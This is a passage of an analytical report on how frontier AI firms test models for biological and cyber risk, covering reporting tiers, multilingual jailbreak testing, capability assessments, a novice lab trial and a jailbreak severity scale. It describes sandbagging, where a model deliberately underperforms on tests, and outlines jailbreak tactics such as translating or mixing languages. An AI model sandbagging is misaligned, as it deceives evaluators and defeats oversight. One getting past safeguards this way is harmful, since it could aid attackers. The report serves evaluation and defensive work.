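| 3 | Those responsible for preventing harm, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private datasets |

An asterisk means that the tier may change depending on the results. For a test with human participants, the public report should say how much biology the participants knew and how well they were trained to use the model.

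The Forum withholds material mainly because of two kinds of hazard. An information hazard is a detail that would help someone do harm, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain a dangerous procedure. An attention hazard is publicity that gives someone the idea of trying. The Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't create either hazard. It is similarly cautious with its own material, and says on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that it publishes material there only after experts have reviewed it.

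A firm can share a weakness more widely once it has fixed it or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months). The Forum also gives "proprietary concerns", which have more to do with competition than with safety, as a reason to keep training data private.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether firms should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing. Many wanted them to, but there wasn't enough consensus, so the Forum put the details in the second tier. It suggests firms might publish the hours spent or the general techniques. Readers need at least that much to interpret a low score. McCaslin and colleagues go further and ask developers to describe elicitation "in sufficient detail" in the public report.

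Some experts also argued for more openness when a firm claims that its model can't do something dangerous, since outsiders need to check the claim and publishing the evidence carries less risk. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. Both positions make sense, but together they mean that the public learns least about the most dangerous models. A firm that releases such a model is also claiming that its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders would have few details with which to check that claim.

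McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy. A developer would leave sensitive details out of its report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Their standard covers benchmarks but not red teaming, though the same arrangement would work for both. The Forum's second tier allows sharing with governments and outside researchers but doesn't ask any of them to report to the public.

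### Testing in other languages

Most of these tests are in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that attackers don't all work in English and that most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. To get past a filter, an attacker might translate a forbidden request, mix two languages in one prompt, or spell a request in a different alphabet.

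The Forum asks testers to do several things about this:

- choose languages by risk, with full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for the rest;
- cover more languages when looking for jailbreaks, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak;
- have native speakers carry out the attacks, and combine their knowledge with that of experts in weapons or hacking;
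- write new tests in each language instead of relying on translations from English;
- test the model and the finished product separately, to find out which of them failed;
- report results by language and type of harm, and check automated graders against people in each language.

It also recommends that tests measure uplift against what a user could find by searching the web in the same language. Local conditions matter too, because an answer that seems harmless where the law restricts access to biological materials may be a serious help in places without such restrictions.

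Testing for dangerous capabilities in many languages would be hard. A firm would need, for example, a virologist who speaks fluent Telugu and whom it can trust with dangerous material. Export control laws may limit who can read the questions, and each additional translator or translation service increases the risk of a leak. The Forum acknowledges the shortage of such people and suggests that government AI institutes could help find them.

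Most of the evidence for all this comes from other kinds of harm. The Forum's main example is a test led by Singapore's AI safety institute with government bodies from several other countries and the EU. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in ten languages. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, but did not measure help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

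Safeguards in other languages lagged slightly behind English, and protection against jailbreaks was generally the weakest. However, English did worse than some other languages on privacy, trailing the best language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. The researchers ran most tests once and had few annotators. The jailbreak questions also put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message, which made it less clear what the model should obey.

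The results most strongly support the advice on automated graders. The researchers had a language model grade the answers and then had people check them. The model and the people disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, most often because the automated grader accepted an answer that gave a warning and then the harmful content. Cultural context also mattered. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

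The Frontier Model Forum says the testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. There were only 699 prompts in English, and the larger figure is apparently the number of translations into the other nine languages. This mistake is similar to the wrong figure in the 2023 brief, but less serious.

The Forum also cites a Stanford paper, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), to show that safety can get worse outside English. The paper supports this for some models, but its results are more mixed than the Forum suggests. The researchers collected 1.9 million answers to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations, many of them the same model at different settings. Of these configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. The 22 included all 16 Grok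 configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

One explanation could be that the models didn't understand the prompts in the rarer languages and so gave useless answers that looked safe. The researchers checked Grok for this and found it in only 2.2% of answers. Translation quality also explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in another language than in English, though a few serious mistranslations had large effects. These findings somewhat weaken the Forum's case against translated tests, at least for ordinary harms.

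The evidence justifies testing in several languages, but not assuming that English is the safest. The Forum is extrapolating for biological and cyber risks, and it admits that most existing benchmarks cover harms such as toxicity and hate speech.

### One finding, step by step

Suppose a firm asks a virologist to test an unreleased model. She describes a dangerous-virus experiment that keeps failing and asks several follow-up questions. The model correctly works out what is wrong.

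The method is red teaming because the tester plays an attacker and adapts to the model's answers. The domain is hazardous biological knowledge, at the build step. The objective depends on which version of the model she is using.

If a red teamer gets harmful advice from a model with no safeguards, she has found a capability. The firm should check whether that capability reaches a threshold in its framework and decide which safeguards the model needs. It should also have her repeat the test and search the web for the same advice, since one good reply may be luck or common knowledge. The firm still wouldn't know whether a beginner could use the advice, so it might run a controlled trial.

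If a virologist testing the finished product gets harmful help from it, she has found a gap in the safeguards. The firm should find out which wording got through and whether it works on other subjects, then fix the problem and test again. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework wouldn't be much use for scoring this gap because, according to Tom's Hardware, its scales measure help with cyberattacks. If the product refuses her, the firm has learned only that the safeguards stopped those questions, and it could ask a Japanese virologist to try them in Japanese.

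Under the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, the firm would tell the public that it ran a virology red-teaming exercise, what kind of expert took part, what it found in general terms, and that it relied on one person. Trusted researchers and officials could see the threat model and a detailed analysis of the expert's conversation. The wording that got past the safeguards would stay with the firm, and perhaps a government agency, until the firm had fixed the problem.

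The Forum's advice on whether to name the model is contradictory. In one place it says a report should name any model that is already public, even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help. In another it says a firm shouldn't publish the name if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If the virologist found the problem after release, the firm could justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

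### Where the categories blur

The general taxonomy treats safeguard evaluation as an objective. The biological taxonomy has no dimension for objectives, so safeguard evaluations appear both as a kind of benchmark and as a label that can apply to some domains. Someone using only the biological taxonomy could record the virologist's finding without noting the most important fact about it, which is whether the safeguards were on.

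Red teaming overlaps with the other methods too. The Forum classifies a RAND study of biological attacks as both red teaming and a controlled study, which seems fair if only some of the people playing attackers had a model. The Forum also says that red teaming usually differs from capability evaluation, but that it can reveal harmful capabilities. NTI avoids this tension by listing red-team exercises as one way to evaluate capabilities.

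The line between a model and its safeguards isn't always clear. A filter is easy to switch off, but firms also train models to refuse requests, and may do so while training them to be helpful. In that case, there may be no fully capable version without safeguards unless the firm makes one for the test.

NTI has set up a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to develop a taxonomy that builds on existing ones, including the Forum's. It wants to distinguish what a test examines from what its results can establish, and stresses that none of these evaluations measures biological risk directly. In one planned exercise, the members would all receive the same finding and each say what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release. If they disagreed, they would try to work out whether they had read the evidence differently, imagined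 different attackers, or set different thresholds.

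## Frontier capability assessments

Even when evaluators agree on what a red teamer found, the developer has to decide whether its model has reached a threshold in its framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers make that decision.

A frontier capability assessment consists of evaluations and an analysis of what the results mean for public safety. These assessments typically cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that could do AI research on their own. Some developers use similar methods to test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it.

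Before testing a model, a firm consults experts to work out who might cause harm, what they would have to do, and where the model could help them. The Forum calls this threat modeling. A firm that worries about a lone attacker with no scientific training needs different tests from one that worries about a government laboratory.

The Forum describes three types of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a model with an earlier one, a bottleneck assessment tests for particular dangerous skills, and a threat simulation assessment acts out much of an attack in a safe form. Each gives better evidence than the one before but is slower and more expensive. A firm can usually stop once an assessment shows the model is safe enough, though the Forum says firms may run the assessments in parallel or out of order.

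### Relative capability assessments

The firm gives the same benchmarks to a new model and to one that it has already assessed. Most of the benchmarks don't have to be about weapons, since models that are better at general science and reasoning tend to be better at dangerous science too. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named these as common choices:

- LAB-Bench, which tests practical tasks in biology research;
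- WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks;
- SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real problems in software;
- MMLU, GPQA and PubMedQA, which test general and scientific knowledge. GPQA has graduate-level questions that people can't easily answer by searching the web.

Firms can also measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model in training suddenly gets much better at predicting virology papers, it has probably learned more virology. Firms can use this measure even before the model can answer questions.

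If the new model consistently scores lower than a model that was safe without special safeguards, the firm can conclude that the new one is safe too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the firm can release it with similar safeguards.

A higher score is harder to interpret. If both models are far below a threshold, a small gain doesn't matter much, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put the new model near it. If they are close to the threshold, the same gain could be real progress toward a dangerous capability, and the firm should test further.

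The comparison is fair only if the firm prompts both models in the same way, tests them at similar stages of development and runs each test several times. The firm also has to check whether the test questions have leaked into the training data, and whether a low score is due to a model refusing to answer.

Small gains can add up, however. If each of five successive models scores 3 points above the last, no single gain looks alarming, but the fifth model is 15 points above the one the firm started with. The Forum says that many developers decide in advance how large a gain, or how much time, will trigger deeper testing. This solves the problem only if the firm measures the gain from the last model it tested thoroughly, and the Forum doesn't specify that baseline.

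Benchmarks can also miss new kinds of ability. A model that has learned to interpret photographs of laboratory work might help a beginner more than its predecessor, even if it does worse on written questions. The Forum wants experts to examine such abilities separately. It also concedes that benchmarks are only indirectly connected to real harm, that researchers often haven't checked whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and that developers run the same benchmark in different ways.

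### Bottleneck assessments

A bottleneck is a step that stops most would-be attackers. If experts think a lack of laboratory skill prevents untrained people from making a biological weapon, the firm tests whether the model can supply that skill. The firm needs a list of bottlenecks from experts, tests that approximate them, and usually a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tests.

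An attacker has to get past every bottleneck, so if a model clearly can't help with one of them, the attack remains infeasible for people who lack that skill, however much the model helps with the rest. But a model that seems to remove every bottleneck on the list might still be little help in practice, so the firm either adds safeguards as a precaution or goes on to a threat simulation.

The Forum suggests expert performance, such as that of someone with a PhD in virology, as a natural threshold. If a novice using the model does much worse than the expert, the bottleneck probably remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk.

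The choice of baseline can change an assessment's result. Virologists with a day and web access will beat virologists with ten minutes and no web access, so a firm that wanted a reassuring result could compare its model with the best-prepared experts it could find. The Forum tells developers to think about the time, resources, incentives and expertise of the people in the baseline, but doesn't recommend particular conditions.

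Firms mainly use expert red teaming at this stage. The Forum describes red teaming here as experts simulating attacks or deliberate misuse, which is narrower than its 2023 definition. Firms typically run automated tests first, then manual ones, and then have experts review the results. If a model gets 60 out of 100 troubleshooting questions right on a benchmark, a red teamer can find out why it gets the others wrong and whether an attacker could get correct answers by asking differently. Firms without the right expertise can hire outside red teamers.

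### Elicitation

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers didn't try hard to get a higher one. As in its 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum bases the required effort on what the assumed attacker could do, which may include using better prompts, software tools and more computing time for the model to reason.

The Forum recommends testing a version of the model that is identical or very similar to the one being released. It also suggests keeping a "low-refusal" version only for testing, with weaker safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous subject, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

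Testers should then work out why the model still fails. A badly worded prompt is easy to fix, while a gap in the model's knowledge may be a real barrier. An attacker might overcome some other failures occasionally but not reliably.

Because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, the Forum suggests leaving a safety buffer between the measured result and the threshold, treating the result as valid for a limited time, or both. The guidance here is permissive, like most of what the Forum publishes on the subject. It doesn't specify the size of the buffer, how soon a result should expire, or a minimum number of hours for elicitation.

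### When to test and who decides

A firm may exempt models from these assessments if they were trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, unless they specialize in a dangerous area such as biological sequences. It may also exempt models it expects to be well behind the frontier on tests such as GPQA. For other models, the Forum suggests tracking benchmark scores and perplexity during training. A sudden jump is a reason to test early. An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

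How early to test also depends on the danger. Low-resource attackers generally need a public release to do much harm, so a firm can test for that risk shortly before release. A model that can act on its own or deceive its testers could cause trouble inside the company before then, and one useful to a sophisticated adversary is dangerous as soon as that adversary could steal it.

A relative assessment takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks once testers have the model, and longer if they find something worrying. The Forum doesn't say how long threat simulations take. If a firm doesn't have enough time, it can add safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result, release the model to a limited group and keep testing. This works better when the model runs on the firm's own servers, where the firm can change the safeguards later,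 than when people can download it.

Most developers keep the team that assesses a model separate from the team that builds it. The Forum says some also appoint reviewers to challenge the assessors' methods, and it suggests having someone other than the assessors make the final decision. That person needs the authority to stop a release and is formally responsible for the remaining risk. This shields the assessors from some pressure, but the decision-maker has to balance safety against the firm's other priorities.

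Firms can also preregister an assessment by writing down the questions, scoring rules and statistical methods before they see any results. This makes it harder to move the threshold after an inconvenient score. The Forum leaves preregistration optional and says it may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it.

### An invented model goes through the sequence

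Suppose a firm has just trained Model B. The firm sold its predecessor, Model A, without special biological safeguards because Model A's ability to help a novice make a pathogen was far below the firm's threshold.

On a biology benchmark, Model A scored 48% and Model B scored 63%. Five runs of Model B differed by no more than 2 points, so the gain wasn't luck. The firm had decided in advance that a gain of more than 10 points would require a bottleneck assessment. The assessment took three days.

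The firm's experts believe that beginners mostly fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong. They write 100 troubleshooting questions, and virologists with web access answer an average of 52 correctly. The release version of Model B answers 33 correctly and refuses to answer 30. A low-refusal version gets 47, or 54 when engineers give it web search and better prompts. The firm then adds a 5-point buffer for techniques people might discover later, which brings the score to 59.

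If the firm had stopped at 33, it would have concluded that Model B was well below expert level. The same model is above expert level at 59, and only the testers' effort and the buffer changed.

Three virologists then spend ten hours each pretending to be beginners. They find that Model B usually diagnoses a problem correctly when they describe it well, but often gives confident, wrong advice when they describe it as a beginner might. This makes them doubt the benchmark result, which suggests that the bottleneck is gone.

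The firm therefore recruits 200 beginners for a harmless version of the laboratory work and gives half of them Model B. Of the 100 without it, 12 finish, compared with 21 of the 100 with it. The best estimate is that Model B raises the success rate by 9 percentage points, but with groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 19 points.

The Forum suggests combining such a result with estimates of how many people would try an attack and how likely they are to succeed outside the laboratory. If 20 people a year would try, Model B would raise the expected number who get through the laboratory stage from 2.4 to 4.2. Nobody knows whether 20 is the right number, or how many of those who got through could obtain the materials and avoid the police. Even with this measurement, the firm's estimate of the risk is still mostly judgment.

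The simulation would also take months, while the firm might plan to release Model B in three weeks. Following the Forum's advice, the firm could add biological safeguards now based on the result of the bottleneck assessment, then use the simulation to decide whether to keep them.

### A real simulation with 153 novices

Researchers led by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biology, ran a trial much like this one in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind.

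The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

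Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together, they modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials and didn't connect into a single process. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

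In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect, so its result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

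Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which wasn't part of the original plan, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the range includes no benefit.

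The models were weakest on DNA assembly, often recommending the wrong sequences or supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group lost some confidence in AI during the trial, while the people who couldn't use it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The laboratory trial's result was very different from what computer-based tests suggest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. A bottleneck assessment that relied on written questions would probably have found more danger than the laboratory trial did. This supports the Forum's suggestion that firms use simulations to calibrate the cheaper tests.

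The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so success in the trial would overstate the danger. But a determined attacker might practice with AI for much longer or use specialized tools, so the trial could also understate it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's three funders, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, and a representative of Sentinel Bio sat on an advisory board that commented on the design and authorized publication. The three firms whose models the participants used are all members of the Forum. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design, and the blinded judging and public analysis code limit how far anyone could have steered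 the result. Still, it would be better if a funder with this much at stake had no say in whether the study was published.

The trial also weakens the Forum's case against preregistration. The researchers preregistered their plan and still changed it when they found problems. For example, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because they could give participants only small volumes of DNA. They made this change before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported it.

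### Forecasts and costs

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's outcome before it was known. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, but the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain.

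The Forum's bottleneck assessments depend on domain experts to say what beginners can't do, but in this case the people who knew the most about viruses made the worst predictions about beginners.

The Forum also suggests surveying experts to translate test results into risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before they saw the trial results and 0.2% afterward. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. A firm could use these estimates to weigh the risk implied by a laboratory result, but they are opinions from people who had just misjudged the trial.

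The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of the Forum's operating revenue in fiscal 2025, though the three funders shared the cost. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, testing several models at once, and using the results to check the benchmarks that firms run for each release. The Forum similarly suggested in 2025 that simulations might be better for periodically measuring the risk from AI in general than for judging a particular release.

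METR's proposal works only if a firm can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. The co-author also thinks that firms should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to build.

### What the cyber report adds

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum applied the same approach to hacking in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, its first technical report on a single type of risk. The Frontier Model Forum found that the members' thresholds had converged on two dangers. One is a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The details still differ:

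| Firm | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network unaided, finds and exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or causes widespread economic damage through scams |
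| Microsoft | Four levels. At "high", meaningfully helps people with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | Two levels. At "high", automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities |

Firms could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. A model that was good only at running large-scale scams might cross a Meta threshold but wouldn't cross Amazon's. Several firms also use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without saying how much help they mean, and the Forum admits that this makes the thresholds hard to compare.

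The Forum also notes a gap in coverage: most thresholds address what a model does for unskilled attackers, and few address well-funded expert groups, who may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft's highest level is an exception, since it includes helping well-resourced experts develop new strategies against hardened targets.

The cyber report describes two kinds of test that don't come up in biology. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or computer. A cyber range is a larger simulated network in which the model might have to get into one machine, gain more privileges and move to others.

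Neither test closely resembles a real attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is told exactly what to look for, and its training data may include a published solution. Cyber ranges are more realistic but usually have no defenders who would notice the intruder. Testers also give their models different tools, so one firm's results aren't directly comparable with another's.

The report describes red teaming at two stages. Before a firm adds safeguards, security experts probe what the model can do, for example by asking it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Afterward, testers try to get around the safeguards in the product as users will receive it. This follows the Forum's 2024 taxonomy, which introduced the separation between testing capabilities and testing safeguards.

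The Forum lists five tasks for bottleneck assessments: planning an attack, discovering a "zero-day" (a flaw that the software's makers don't know about), developing complex malware, gaining more access within a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. The firm asks whether the model does these significantly better than other available resources. Programs that scan for known flaws already exist, for instance, so a model that only matched them would add little danger. For biology, the Forum suggested a human expert as the baseline instead.

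The Forum treats the five tasks as signs that a firm should weigh together, unlike bottlenecks in biology, where failing one might be enough to clear a model. It advises against relying on a single test, but says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. This leaves each firm free to decide when it has enough evidence.

### How the benchmarks have aged

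A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones get almost everything right. The Forum expected this to happen and said in 2025 that developers would have to keep making harder tests.

Firms could once help rule out danger by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but models improved quickly and now beat experts on most of them. According to METR, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR's co-author observes that models tend to beat new benchmarks within months. Benchmarks are also expensive to develop; LAB-Bench cost about $2.9 million, $1 million more than the novice trial.

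In biology, firms can mostly no longer make the easiest argument for safety in a bottleneck assessment, which is that the model scores below experts. A firm whose model beats the experts now has to run a simulation, add safeguards or find a harder test, even though the trial showed that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous.

The Forum's February 2026 report listed SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, among the benchmarks that members cited for cyber risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all used it. Ten days later, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed,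 at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In September, Epoch AI also rated the benchmark as flawed.

The leaks make models look better than they are and the faulty tests make them look worse, but these errors don't reliably cancel out. This is a serious problem for a relative assessment. A new model might beat an old one because it has memorized more of the answers, or might seem no better because the remaining problems have tests that are impossible to pass.

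GPQA is also a fixed set of questions, so its questions can leak and its scores can reach a ceiling. But the Forum also uses it for the less demanding task of identifying models too far behind to need a full assessment. A test that the best models have nearly mastered can still do this, because a model that gets half the questions wrong is clearly behind. Such a test can't distinguish between two models that both get nearly everything right, so it would be a poor warning of a jump at the frontier.

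The cyber report lists nine benchmarks, and for seven of them it names only one member firm. Even if every benchmark were sound, outsiders would have few shared scores for comparing the firms.

### Objections and the Forum's replies

Experts may choose the wrong bottlenecks to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of whether it can come up with ideas for new biological threats, but could still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. It suggests consulting more experts, leaving a safety margin and checking the bottlenecks against simulations.

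The novice trial shows why the last of these matters most. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. A firm that had treated cell culture as the bottleneck would have been relying on a weak barrier.

A second worry is that testers may not bring out everything a model can do. The Forum answers this worry most fully, with low-refusal models, buffers and expiry dates. These measures should work fairly well for tests of the model itself, provided the firm assumes a realistic attacker.

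Capability assessments work less well when people are part of the test, because they may use the model badly. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In the study of computer-based tasks, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Real novices might use AI just as badly, in which case the trial's result is realistic, or they might improve with practice. The Forum says negative results should be interpreted cautiously but doesn't say how much training participants should get.

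Firms also usually test one model at a time. An attacker could get ideas from one model and practical instructions from another, even if neither could provide both. The Forum acknowledges this limitation of bottleneck assessments but offers no specific remedy. One possible remedy is to let participants switch freely between models from different companies, as they could in the trial, which included models from three. However, such a trial can't measure how much any one firm's model contributed.

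Finally, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2025, the Forum said that models showed only a basic ability to manipulate results when told to, and that unprompted sandbagging didn't yet appear to be a significant risk. Some developers had begun to compare a model's answers with one another and to look for suspicious patterns in its reasoning. The Forum hoped that research into models' inner workings would eventually help.

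These checks would probably catch a model's clumsy attempt to hide its abilities. If the firm's trend predicted a score of 60 and the model got 35, someone would investigate. But a score of 55 against a threshold of 58 would look like an ordinary weak result. Testing a low-refusal version wouldn't help if that version also deliberately underperformed. The Forum's February 2026 report still listed models that might conceal their abilities as a subject for continuing work.

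## Rating the severity of jailbreaks

When people find ways around the safeguards on a capable model, the firm has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum released its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 to guide that decision for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum explains the need for the scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little use to anyone, while others could give criminals dangerous capabilities. Without a common method, firms may rate the same jailbreak differently, or patch minor ones before serious ones.

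Firms probably can't fix every jailbreak. Anthropic says this about its own models, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The essay also cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, who argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt because people can phrase the same request in endless ways.

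### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an advanced ability to write exploits. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone until July 1.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had allegedly found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic then ran its own tests and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak a borderline case involving routine defensive work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes it as "alleged" and "narrow".

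Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation checked the result. Anthropic also widened what it calls the safety margin, so Fable 5's classifiers block any cybersecurity request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some harmless ones.

The government and Anthropic had disagreed about how bad a jailbreak was and had no agreed way to settle it. On July 2, Anthropic published a draft severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing program. Anthropic hoped developers and governments could use it to discuss the risk from each jailbreak in consistent terms.

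The Forum's scale followed four months later. Tom's Hardware found the two scales "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. Anthropic probably did, since its head of public affairs thanks the security experts "across member companies who put this together" in the Forum's announcement. Every member firm except Meta supplied a supportive statement for the announcement, but none of those five firms promised to use the scale.

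Anthropic had an obvious interest in how such a scale would work. Its draft gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that took its models offline for nearly three weeks would get that rating. The scale could still be sound, because the government may well have overreacted, but a jailbreak's rating depends heavily on who decides what attackers could have done without it.

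### The Forum's four dimensions

An assessor gives a jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing models or tools can already do as much | The model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it to others | Works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
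| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | The finder needs a large computing budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain is the hardest of the four to score, because the assessor has to compare the jailbroken model with everything else an attacker could use, including services sold on the black market. For example, criminals can already pay someone to carry out a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing would score 0, or higher if the model's attack were better than the ones for sale.

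The two ends of this dimension use different baselines. An assessor gives a 0 by comparing the model with outside tools, but a 3 by comparing it with itself without safeguards. The two comparisons probably agree for a leading model. But if someone completely removes the safeguards of a small model that is worse at hacking than free software, the jailbreak could be scored as a 3 because it unlocks everything the model can do, or as a 0 because it gives the attacker nothing new. The Forum presumably intends the 0, since it treats gain over the alternatives as decisive.

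A high score for scope usually indicates a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets past safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. These aren't rare. According to AI Frontiers, one of its authors found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. If a firm had a hundred universal jailbreaks to fix, many would probably get similar scores, so the scale wouldn't help it much in choosing among them.

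### How the scores combine

The Forum groups the dimensions into severity, meaning how serious the jailbreak is, and likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find and use it. Capability gain and scope evidently belong to severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery to likelihood. The assessor then combines the two into a final rating from low to critical.

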